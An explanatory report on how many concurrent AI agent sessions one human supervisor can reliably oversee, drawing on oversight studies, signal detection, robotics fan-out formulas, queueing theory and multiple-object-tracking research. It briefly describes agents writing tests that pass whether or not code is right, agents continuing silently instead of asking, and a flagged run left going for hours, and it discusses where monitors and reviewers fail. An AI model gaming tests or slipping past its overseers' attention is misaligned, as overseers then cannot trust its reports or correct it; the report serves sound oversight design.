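# How many concurrent AI agent sessions one human supervisor can reliably oversee

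## What supervising an AI agent session involves and what counts as reliable

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and repeating. An agent session is one run of an agent on one task, with its own history. A person can read, answer, redirect or stop a session. Since a session can run for minutes or hours without help, one person can start several and be responsible for all of them. The supervision ratio is the number of concurrent sessions one supervisor is responsible for.

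How high that ratio can go matters to software teams, the heaviest users of agents so far, and to regulators. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Designers of agent systems rarely ask whether the overseer could do the job at all.

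### One developer, three sessions

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer with three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One session builds a user interface feature, one fixes a server bug and one writes tests. The bug session stops to ask for clarification, and the interface session reports that it has finished. If the test session had also misread a requirement and were writing tests that would pass whether or not the code was right, it would look on the screen exactly like a session that was going well.

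Before any of this, the developer had to divide the job into three tasks that would not conflict and assign them. Of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed, 11 split their work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes afterwards took longer than doing the tasks one by one.

The supervisor must then notice that a session needs attention. These developers usually stepped in after one of four signals: a report of completion, a request for clarification, an error, or an unexpected delay. They most often missed the requests and the errors, typically because they were absorbed in another window. The problem in the faulty test session is even harder to notice, because the session gives no signal until it reports completion, which suggests that all is well.

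After noticing the question from the bug session, the developer must recall what that session was for. One interviewee, after working in one window for a while, "couldn't even remember" the instructions given in another. This person had lost situation awareness, which is knowing what each supervised system is doing, what that means, and what it is likely to do next. A developer who knows only that the test session is running has just the beginning of this awareness. It also becomes outdated. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that a continuously operating agent acts between human observations, so the choice that mattered may be long past when somebody looks.

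Judging an agent's work is hard even with full attention on a single session. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the supplied checks. One billing function, for instance, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In 65 of the 71 usable attempts with a silent defect, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory check, but in only 40 did they check a risk that the task's requirements raised. In 35 the checking produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 the participant understood that evidence. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, two of them by reading and editing the code directly. The largest drop, from 65 attempts to 40, occurred because participants were checking the wrong things.

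Last, the developer has to intervene, and this can fail too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and some found mid-run correction inefficient and unreliable. One said that giving an agent the right context after it went astray did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. A supervisor who catches the problem late then loses the work done so far and has to assign the task again.

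### Four forms of oversight

How many sessions one person can manage depends heavily on which of these tasks the person has to do, so it helps to separate four forms of oversight.

In live watching, the person follows the agent's actions as they happen and must notice problems unaided. Reading speed limits how much one person can follow. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads roughly 5. A single session, while it is writing, therefore produces text at least six times as fast as its supervisor can read it, and someone watching three sessions can only sample their output.

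A supervisor who answers on request leaves the agent alone until it asks a question, seeks permission or reports that it has finished. The supervisor's load depends on how often sessions call and how long each call takes, the two quantities that determine fan-out (the number of agents one person can keep working). Calls can be frequent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Answering on request means much less watching, but the supervisor catches only what the agent raises. It can also lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests without paying close attention.

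In review of finished work, the person checks the result, and perhaps the record, after the agent has stopped. Finished work can wait, so the number of sessions that ran at once hardly matters compared with how quickly work arrives and how quickly the person can judge it. Participants in the Python experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task, including prompting, when they recognised a silent defect, and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. At the slower pace, five or six single-function tasks fill an hour, regardless of how many agents wrote them. Review also comes too late to prevent actions the agent cannot undo.

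In screened oversight, software inspects every session and passes only the flagged ones to a person, so the nominal ratio of sessions to supervisors can become enormous. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and that people review about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. The reviewers oversee only the 50 or so transcripts they read and depend on software for the rest.

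Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 29.6% of its cases and the other 39.2%, about a third more.

Dhanorkar and colleagues also list four forms of supervision, but two of them, setting limits in advance and planning jointly with the agent, happen before the run and so belong to assigning. The other two correspond to live watching, which the developers in their study rarely did, and review of finished work, which those developers discussed most. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, counts the formal right to override an output as a separate form. It seems better to treat that right as a condition of all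 four, since a supervisor without it can only watch.

In practice, one person mixes forms of supervision within the same hour. The developer with three sessions answers the agent's questions about the bug when it asks and reviews the interface work once it is finished. Neither activity would catch worthless tests while the test session is running. To do that, the developer would need to watch the session or have an automated check that flags such tests.

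### What reliable means

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the supervisor gathers cues until they justify action. This requires that the relevant information is available and that the supervisor detects it and interprets it correctly.

Signal detection also supplies the arithmetic. A session either has a real problem or does not, and the supervisor either acts or does not, which makes four outcomes: a hit, a miss, a false alarm, or a sound session left alone. Two rates follow:

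- detection rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses), where a hit counts only if it comes in time to act
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + sound sessions left alone)

A supervisor's detection rate and false-alarm rate mean little without each other, since a supervisor who stops every session detects every fault. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test that shows this trade-off in AI reviewers. Several models reviewed changes to scientific code, some with planted defects. The model that caught the most defects, 46 of the 47 that reached it, also wrongly rejected the most sound changes, 40 of 69.

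Reviewing the model's rejections would be tiring. Suppose one change in twenty is defective and the model's two rates hold. Out of 1,000 changes, it would reject about 49 defective ones and about 550 sound ones, so the supervisor would review roughly twelve rejections to find one real defect. Reviewing the other eleven would take attention that other sessions needed.

The third component is delay. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours before anyone stopped it. Whether a detection is "in time" depends on what the agent could do meanwhile. A day may be soon enough for code on an unmerged branch,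 but even seconds may be too long if the agent is deleting a database.

Misses are hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many there were. The usual solution is to plant faults and count how many of them people find. The US Transportation Security Administration tests its baggage screeners this way by projecting fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray images. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes periodic tests of the same kind for people who review AI work. It also proposes some warning signs that are easier to measure: queue length, review time compared with the time available for the decision, and how often the reviewer overrides the machine compared with how often the machine errs. Someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work. Tests with planted faults probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because people behave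 differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of this kind on the human reviewers behind AI companies' monitoring systems.

These measures are all distinct from throughput, the amount of work that gets finished. If ten sessions all run to completion, that shows the agents' persistence but not whether the supervisor oversaw them reliably. When 16 developers used the supervision dashboard that Long and colleagues built, they completed tickets at a 63% higher rate, but neither their sense of control nor their perceived success in redirecting agents improved significantly. *LAAF* makes a related distinction between ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, and substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence.

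A supervisor's confidence cannot replace a measured detection rate. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect.

A person's detection rate can also vary. Automation complacency means checking less because a system is usually right. This can be reasonable, since checking good work mostly wastes time, but it leaves people less prepared when the system does fail. In the Python experiment, complacency may have set in after a single correct task. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task had come in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds, a test full of planted faults will overstate how well the same person detects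 defects when agents rarely fail.

### Counting sessions

A claim that somebody supervises ten agents can describe very different workloads. Four things need pinning down.

Sub-agents are the most obvious source of error in counting sessions. A sub-agent is started by another agent and reports to that agent instead of to the person. OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If one lead agent reports for all the others, the person has one session to supervise. It makes sense to count only the sessions that report directly to the person and to state the number of sub-agents separately. Leaving out the sub-agents would hide a risk, because the supervisor sees only the lead agent's account, and Mitchell and colleagues note that failures can arise when one agent does not pass on what another needs.

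Sessions also differ in length and stakes. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer reads and approves every line of code meant for a larger system, while another is content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Five sessions of the first kind could be more work to supervise than twenty of the second. A supervision ratio therefore means little without a description of the tasks, even if it is averaged across both kinds.

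An open session may be idle. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. At that rate, someone with ten open sessions has about two running at a typical moment. The other eight don't need watching, but they still count toward the number of sessions per supervisor, because the person is responsible for them and must recall each one when returning to it. Studies should report both the number of open sessions and the number running. A high idle share also suggests that the supervisor, not the agents, is limiting how fast the work gets done.

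The last confusion is between the number of sessions in a day and the number running at once. The average number running at once equals the rate at which sessions start multiplied by their average length. A developer who starts three ten-minute sessions an hour gets through 24 in an eight-hour day, with an average of half a session running at any time. If each session lasted two hours, the number running at once would level off at six. Company figures also mix the two counts. Anthropic's figure of roughly 30,000 agents in August 2026 counts those at work at any one time, while its figure of 100,000 flags covers a week. Either figure can be divided by the number of staff, but only the count at one time bears on how many sessions a person has to keep in mind at once.

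## Calculating a ceiling from how often agents need attention

Two averages give a first estimate of how many sessions one person can keep going. Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with one session, including recalling its state. Suppose each session runs alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. While one session runs, the supervisor can attend to four others for 3 minutes each. The total of five sessions is called the fan-out.

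### The fan-out formula

The formula comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a measure of how far a robot stretches its operator's attention. They start from a curve of the robot's effectiveness after the operator looks away. Somebody sets a minimum acceptable level, and the neglect time is how long the robot stays above it. One robot then takes up this share of the operator's time:

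- attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is one divided by that share:

- fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In the example, each session takes 3 minutes of the supervisor's time in every 15, so five sessions take all of it. Utilisation, the share of time the supervisor is busy with sessions, is then 100%.

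Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that neglect time depends on the minimum standard someone sets. Raising that standard shortens neglect time and lowers fan-out for the same robot. The same should hold for agents, so an agent writing a rough prototype should have a longer neglect time than one writing production code.

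Crandall and colleagues also extended the idea to teams of different robots. A mixed team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. One session that needs frequent attention can therefore make a set infeasible even when the average workload is low. Suppose one session can run unattended for 5 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, while two others can run for 30 minutes and then need 4 minutes each. On average, the three keep the supervisor busy only 40% of the time. But if both long sessions stop just after the short one restarts, handling them takes 8 minutes, which is 3 minutes longer than the short one can safely be left alone.

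*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the formula. Groups of eight people raced to search simulated mazes, and each person had 18 robots to command. Neglect times measured in advance were too long, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and set short goals when they did not trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one instruction until the robot stops making progress or receives another. In the more cluttered mazes, robots that planned their own routes stayed active 3.3 times as long as the simplest ones, and people kept 3.5 times as many of them moving (5.1 on average against 1.5). That is close to the proportional rise expected if interaction time stayed the same.

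Their version also exposes an assumption in the "plus one", which counts the robot the operator is dealing with. That is fair if the robot keeps moving meanwhile, as a car does while someone steers it, but an agent that has stopped to ask a question does no work until it gets an answer. So in the example, five open sessions mean four agents working and one waiting for an answer.

### Waiting in line and waiting unnoticed

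The simple formula assumes that a session gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of delay. A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. Or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs anything. Both go into the denominator:

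- corrected fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue wait + unnoticed wait) + 1

They measured these delays with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones on missions against air defences. An interaction took 81.5 seconds on average, and a wait in the queue took 35 seconds. When an operator failed to notice that a drone needed attention, the average delay was 264 seconds. The researchers counted time as unnoticed waiting only if a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing else. Overload could still have been a cause. The researchers note that people can lose situation awareness when they have too much to do as well as when they are bored, and they thought the pattern of these delays showed that some operators were nearing their limit. Unnoticed waiting made up 63% of all delay in the quieter runs and 72% in the busier ones, with interaction time counted as delay.

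Including the delays cut the calculated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The 36% cut was for software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, and the unnoticed delays varied enormously, so these percentages should not be applied directly to coding agents. I do expect the order of the delays to be the same for any supervisor.

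In the running example, suppose each stopped session waits 1 minute in line and another 2 minutes before the supervisor notices it. The corrected fan-out is 12 ÷ 6 + 1, or 3 instead of 5. These waits take none of the supervisor's time, but they lower the fan-out because a stalled session is not doing its job, so the number no longer measures only how busy the supervisor is. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit, not a prediction. The formula also has a gap, because the queue wait it takes as an input depends on the number of sessions it is meant to find.

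### When sessions stop at random

Queueing theory fills that gap with a model from factories, in which one repairer looks after several machines that break down at unpredictable times. Here the machines are sessions and the repairer is the supervisor. Each session runs for a random time, stops, waits its turn, gets attention and runs again. The standard version assumes exponentially distributed times, so a session that has been running for an hour is as likely to stop in the next minute as one that has just started. Under this assumption, many runs are short and a few are very long.

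Shekhar, Raina and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey on Queues in Machining System*, give the formulas. With N sessions, one supervisor, and r standing for interaction time divided by neglect time, the probability that the supervisor is idle is:

- P(idle) = 1 ÷ the sum, for n from 0 to N, of [N! ÷ (N − n)!] × rⁿ

Each term in the sum is the relative probability that n sessions are stopped at once. In the example, r is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25. For three sessions, the terms are 1, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.094, which add up to 2.219. The supervisor is idle 1 ÷ 2.219, or 45%, of the time and busy the other 55%.

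The average wait follows from the utilisation. A supervisor who is busy 55% of the time, at 3 minutes a call, handles one call every 5.5 minutes. With three sessions taking turns, each gets attention every 16.4 minutes. Running and interaction account for 15 of those, so the remaining 1.4 minutes are queueing:

- mean queue wait = N × interaction time ÷ utilisation − interaction time − neglect time

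The same steps give the other rows below. The last column assumes that the supervisor takes calls in the order they come.

| Open sessions | Supervisor busy | Mean queue wait | Sessions running, on average | Calls that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 min | 2.2 | 2% |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 min | 2.8 | 5% |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 min | 3.2 | 10% |
| 8 | 97% | 9.8 min | 3.9 | 42% |

With five sessions, the number the fan-out formula gives, the supervisor is idle a fifth of the time, yet a stopped session waits longer than it takes to deal with it. Sometimes all five are running and the supervisor has nothing to do. At other times three stop together, and the supervisor can't use the earlier idle time to handle them. Sztrik (2001), in *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*, derives a "saturation number" for such queues, 1 plus running time divided by service time,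 which is the same as the fan-out formula. Sztrik notes that this many could run without interfering with each other only "if nature were kind" and every running and service time were fixed.

Putting these waits into the corrected formula gives a ceiling of three sessions. The waits for three sessions give a limit of 12 ÷ 4.4 + 1 = 3.7, so three fit, but the waits for four lower it to 12 ÷ 5.4 + 1 = 3.2, so four do not. This assumes the supervisor notices every call immediately. Utilisation suggests a similar limit, since Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did markedly worse above 70%, and four sessions already reach 69%.

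Going from five sessions to eight adds 60% more sessions but only 0.7 of a running session, because the other 2.3 mostly wait. A stopped session makes no further calls, so the queue cannot grow forever, and overload leaves agents idle. Reid and colleagues warn that saturated oversight can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. A supervisor with eight sessions open might notice only that everything takes a while. If that supervisor responds by starting more sessions, the backlog can grow without limit.

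The tolerable wait depends on what the agent has done or is about to do. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait with the time in which an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, asking a person is too slow, and the remedies are more supervisors, fewer requests, or blocking that kind of action outright. The average wait can mislead, because with five sessions and a 10-minute window, one request in ten misses the window even though the average wait is 3.7 minutes.

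Waits can also be longer than the exponential assumption predicts. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people reviewing AI work, where most checks are quick but a few turn into long repairs. Suppose nine calls in ten take 1 minute and the tenth takes 21. The average is still 3 minutes, but at the same utilisation the paper's formula gives waits 2.5 times as long as exponential call times would. The formula assumes that new work keeps arriving however long the backlog is, so the effect on a fixed set of sessions would probably be smaller. Agents that call at regular intervals would do better than the table suggests.

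### What longer runs do to the ceiling

A supervisor can oversee more sessions if agents run longer between calls. If neglect time doubles to 24 minutes and interaction time stays at 3, fan-out rises from 5 to 9. In the random model, the supervisor can then handle seven sessions at 69% utilisation, the same level as four sessions before, with an average wait of 3.4 minutes.

But an agent that has worked for 24 minutes has usually produced more to check. If interaction time also doubles, to 6 minutes, fan-out is 24 ÷ 6 + 1, which is still 5. The supervisor gets half as many interruptions, each twice as long. The utilisation figures don't change, because they depend only on the ratio of the two times. The waits do double, so with five sessions, a stopped one now waits 7.5 minutes.

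Most cases will lie somewhere between these two. Part of an interaction is a fixed cost, such as recalling what the task was, and part grows with the amount of work to check. Say the fixed part is 1 minute and each minute of agent work takes 10 seconds to check:

| Agent runs alone for | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 min | 3 min | 5.0 |
| 24 min | 5 min | 5.8 |
| 60 min | 11 min | 6.5 |
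| 4 hours | 41 min | 6.9 |

Fan-out never reaches 7, however long the agent runs. Longer runs spread the fixed overhead over more work, but they also leave the supervisor with more work to check. To reach 7 or more, the supervisor has to check each minute of work faster or leave some of it unchecked.

Nobody seems to have measured these two parts separately for agents, so the 10 seconds is only an illustration. There are reasons to think the part that grows is large. Mitchell and colleagues describe the records of agent runs as dense, long and scattered across components that can change or disappear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey in which 74% of the 86 deployed systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, a post on a software company's blog, the engineer Duthu (2026) describes going from a limit of two coding agents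 to as many as a dozen in eleven weeks. By then, the bottleneck had become reviewing code rather than writing it. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the table.

The fixed part may grow. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that operators who have only been monitoring notice failures later and need time to reconstruct what the system was doing. Having more sessions adds to this. Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction effort to rise with fan-out, because the operator must choose among more robots and recall more situations. Olsen and Wood later found signs of this. When they slowed one type of robot to a fifth of its top speed, so that each could go longer without help, people kept 4.4 robots moving instead of 1.6, but the calculated effort per interaction rose by 39%.

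That experiment also shows why a high fan-out is not a goal in itself. A slower robot has a higher fan-out because it needs attention less often, but it gets less done. The same would be true of a slower language model.

Twelve minutes is also too high for much everyday use. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn, the work it does between one human input and the next, lasted about 45 seconds, according to Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering. At that length, overseeing five agents would leave 11 seconds for each interaction. But the formula uses the average, which a few much longer runs can raise well above the median. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, using data from a company that measures developers' work, found that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour. Someone who delegates only long tasks could have an average well above 12 minutes, but will have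 more to read at the end of each task.

### What the models leave out

A session enters these queues when it stops or asks for help, so the session writing worthless tests in the earlier example would not join until it had finished. Its silence would also raise the calculated fan-out. If an agent that should have stopped with a question after 12 minutes guesses instead and continues until minute 24, its measured neglect time doubles and its fan-out rises from 5 to 9. Olsen and Goodrich saw this problem with robots, which can close in on a target quickly while driving into a dead end.

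The basic formula does not include time spent looking for silent failures. A one-minute spot check in the middle of each 12-minute run would raise the attention each session needs from 3 to 4 minutes in every 15, and lower the fan-out from 5 to 3.75. The check helps only if a minute is long enough to see the problem.

Haste is harder to put into a formula because it makes the ceiling look higher. A supervisor who cuts each interaction from 3 minutes to 2 has an apparent fan-out of 7. Bartolucci and Vivo also account for the errors that slip through. Suppose a 3-minute check misses an error in 5% of runs, a 2-minute check misses one in 10%, and each missed error later takes 30 minutes to repair. Including repairs, each run then takes an average of 4.5 minutes with the careful check and 5 with the quick one, so the quick check lowers fan-out from 3.7 to 3.4. If somebody else does the repairs,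 the supervisor never sees the difference. Their model also implies that a reviewer who sensibly weighs missed errors against delays will check less when more work is coming through, because time spent on one draft holds up all the others.

The queue model also assumes a supervisor who never tires. Five sessions in the example generate 16 calls an hour, or 128 in an eight-hour day, and this supervisor handles the last call in the same 3 minutes and with the same care as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead models a reviewer whose attention declines with every request. In its simulations, sending the reviewer every action is less safe than sending only some, because routine approvals use up attention needed for dangerous ones. The simulations used scored actions and did not observe people, so the best rate of requests for a real supervisor remains unknown.

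Finally, an average wait counts every minute equally, whether the session is tidying documentation or holding up a payment. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, warn that late attention to a high-priority task can be catastrophic where time is critical. Taking the most urgent call first helps, but isn't always best. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, each with its own penalty for delay, and prove that no rule that treats each task separately can be optimal, because answering one question delays all the others. In their model, an agent that lacks some information can search for it, ask the person, or get on with parts of the task that don't depend on it. An agent with plenty of other work may even do better to ask early, since the person can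 answer while it carries on.

In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced a combined measure of delay, searching and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask questions. Better timing of questions could therefore make a given number of sessions easier to supervise. But Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, so the simulations don't measure how many mistakes the supervisor catches.

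## Laboratory limits on tracking several things at once

In the queueing models, a supervisor notices every stopped session immediately, and no session goes wrong without stopping. To fill either gap, we need to know how many things one person can monitor at once. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1980s with a laboratory task called multiple-object tracking. People try to follow several marked objects moving among otherwise identical unmarked ones, and they can usually follow about four.

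### A tracking trial

*Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988) introduced the task. Participants had to keep their eyes on a small square in the middle of a screen that also showed ten white crosses, and the trial ended if they looked away. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. The rest were distractors. The flashing then stopped, and all ten crosses moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. Partway through, a solid white square replaced one cross for about a twelfth of a second, and participants had to press a key only if that cross was a target.

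Once the crosses start moving, nothing on the screen distinguishes a target from a distractor. A participant who loses a target can't find it again by looking harder, because only its position some seconds ago sets it apart.

Seven students did 500 trials each. With five targets, they detected 85.6% of the flashes on targets. Someone who tracked 4.3 of the five targets and never guessed would score roughly the same, but so could someone who tracked all five slightly imperfectly. Individual students missed between 6% and 28% of flashes with five targets, and between 0% and 8% with one. As the number of targets rose, students detected a smaller share of flashes and responded more slowly. They did not compensate by pressing the key more freely, since false alarms, which occurred on 4.9% of trials, did not increase significantly.

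A second experiment by Pylyshyn and Storm suggests that participants were following several positions in parallel rather than checking the targets one at a time. Someone checking one at a time would have to remember where each target had been and return to that spot later. By then the target would have moved, and another cross might be closer to the remembered spot. Pylyshyn and Storm chose speeds and distances at which this strategy would succeed no more than about 40% of the time, even with generous assumptions about how fast attention can move, but participants got 87% right.

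Later experiments often ask people to click on all the targets at the end, and lucky guesses inflate the raw scores. Horowitz, Klieger and colleagues (2007), in *Tracking unique objects*, correct for this. Suppose there are t targets and a places to click, and the person has really tracked k targets. They click on those k correctly and guess the rest, so the expected number of correct clicks is:

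- correct clicks = k + (t − k)² ÷ (a − k)

Solving for k gives the number tracked, corrected for guessing. Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the roles of working memory and visual attention*, compared students who regularly played soccer or rugby with others who rowed, swam or ran. With four fast targets among eight discs, the team players identified 84% of targets and the others 77%, while random clicking would identify 50%. After correction, the team players tracked about 3.3 discs and the others about 2.8.

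Differences between individuals are larger than that. Harris and colleagues report that people in an experiment by Oksama and Hyona (2004), *Is multiple object tracking carried out automatically by an early vision mechanism*, tracked between two and six objects and were spread fairly evenly across that range. People with better visual short-term memory and faster attention switching tracked more. An average of four could therefore be badly wrong for a particular supervisor. Most participants in these experiments were students or other young adults, so the average may be too high for older supervisors.

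### Why the number is not always four

In *How many objects can you track* (Alvarez and Franconeri, 2007), sixteen circles moved around a screen, with one to eight of them as targets. Participants pressed keys to adjust the circles' speed until they found the fastest speed at which they could follow every target for about five seconds. In a second session, they did ordinary tracking trials at their chosen speeds and were right about 94% of the time regardless of the number of targets, so their settings were accurate.

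The top speed at which people could track targets fell with every added target. If people had four independent trackers, it would have stayed the same from one target to four and dropped only after that. Going from one target to two lowered the top speed by 30%, and each further doubling lowered it by about the same amount, so people could track four targets at only about 40% of the speed they could manage for one. If this trend continued, the top speed would reach zero at about eight targets. At some high speeds, each of the 12 people analysed could follow only one circle.

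Alvarez and Franconeri also describe trying to follow four circles moving at the fastest speed at which a person can track one. All four seem to scatter at once, and the person may lose track of them all. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that someone who takes on too many things can lose track of more than the extra ones.

Speed may matter mainly because it brings objects close together. *Tracking Multiple Objects Is Limited Only by Object Spacing* reports two experiments in which large changes in speed and tracking time made no difference as long as the distribution of distances between objects stayed the same. On this view, people can confuse a target with a distractor when the two pass close together, which happens more often when objects move faster. Other researchers think speed also impairs tracking directly. Jiang, Matuk and colleagues (2026) note in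 *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* that a designer can treat the two explanations alike, since fast displays are harder to follow either way.

Spacing matters even when people only have to pick out locations. Alvarez and Franconeri cite an earlier experiment in which people could select only two or three locations at once when items were close together, but six or seven when they were far apart. They explain both results by saying that attention to each object gets coarser as people spread it over more objects, until the area they attend to around a target also includes a distractor.

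How well people track targets also depends on where the targets are on the screen. Each half of the brain does the early processing for the opposite half of the visual field. *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking* (Hudson, Howe and Little, 2012) describes a 2005 experiment by Alvarez and Cavanagh that tested whether each half has its own limit. People tracked four targets as accurately as two if the four were split evenly between left and right, but accuracy dropped sharply when all four were on one side. The familiar limit of four targets might therefore be a limit of two on each side.

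This finding is of limited use for arranging windows, because left and right depend on where the eyes are pointing. Tracking experiments usually ask people to keep looking at the centre, but a supervisor looks around, so a window that was on the left a moment ago may now be in the middle of their view. Spreading sessions over two monitors would therefore not reliably double a supervisor's capacity.

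### Fixed slots or shared attention

Pylyshyn explained the limit with visual indexes, or FINSTs (short for "fingers of instantiation"), a small set of mental pointers that stay attached to objects as they move. Somebody with four indexes can track at most four objects. The rival view is that all the objects share one supply of attention, so each one gets less as more are added.

If people have a fixed number of attention slots, a supervisor can add a second, third or fourth session without watching the others any less well, but a fifth goes unwatched. If people instead divide their attention among all the sessions, each additional one, starting with the second, makes them somewhat worse at watching the others.

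The best evidence for slots is how often the same number appears. *One to Four, and Nothing More* describes a limit of three or four items across studies of short-term memory, attention and counting, and reports a limit on how many targets people can plan a reaching movement towards at once. The parallel tracking in Pylyshyn and Storm's second experiment also fits a set of pointers that work at the same time. Their first experiment fits this theory less well, because misses and response times rose with the number of targets. Pylyshyn and Storm accepted that a purely parallel process could produce this pattern only if it drew on a limited resource.

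The speed experiment is even harder to explain with a pure slot theory. If people had four independent slots, their top tracking speed should not fall when they go from one target to two, but it fell by 30%. A mixed theory, in which the slots also share a resource, could explain this early decline, but Alvarez and Franconeri saw no sudden break at four targets or any other number.

Crowe, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed unequal attention allocation during multiple object tracking*, tested whether people can deliberately divide their attention unevenly. Two target discs carried numbers, such as 75 and 25, showing how likely participants were to be asked about each. After the discs had moved for several seconds, participants reported which way one target had been heading. They were less accurate about a low-priority target than about one of two equally important targets, but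 they were not clearly more accurate about a high-priority target.

Crowe and colleagues point out that uneven attention doesn't by itself rule out slots. They compare slots to ice cubes and a shared resource to water. Someone with four ice cubes can give three to one target and one to the other, but water can be divided in any proportion. Their results on finer divisions were inconclusive.

On balance, the evidence favours some kind of shared limit, though probably not a single one for the whole visual field. Holcombe's review, *Attending to Moving Objects* (2023), concludes that the number of objects people can track varies with the display and that each half of the visual field has its own limit. Holcombe also warns that general thinking skills can affect results on tracking tasks, which makes it harder to identify what limits tracking itself. It is safer to assume that every extra session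 makes a supervisor's oversight somewhat less reliable, even well before the fourth.

### Knowing which is which

Participants in the standard task only have to know that an object is one of the targets, while a supervisor has to know which session it is. Horowitz and colleagues tested how much harder this is by using cartoon animals instead of identical shapes. Eight different animals, four of them targets, moved around a screen with 20 cactuses. After 13 to 20 seconds, all the animals disappeared behind cactuses, and the participant had to click either every cactus hiding a target or the one hiding a particular animal, such as the zebra.

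In the first experiment, people tracked an estimated 2.9 animals when asked to find all the targets, but only 1.6 when asked to find a particular one. According to the formula for finding a particular target, someone with a capacity of 1.6 picks the right animal only about 43% of the time. In later experiments, the estimates ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 for finding all the targets and from 1.4 to 2.6 for finding a particular one. The animals looked different from one another until they went behind the cactuses, so clear labels did not eliminate the difficulty of finding a particular animal once the labels were out of sight.

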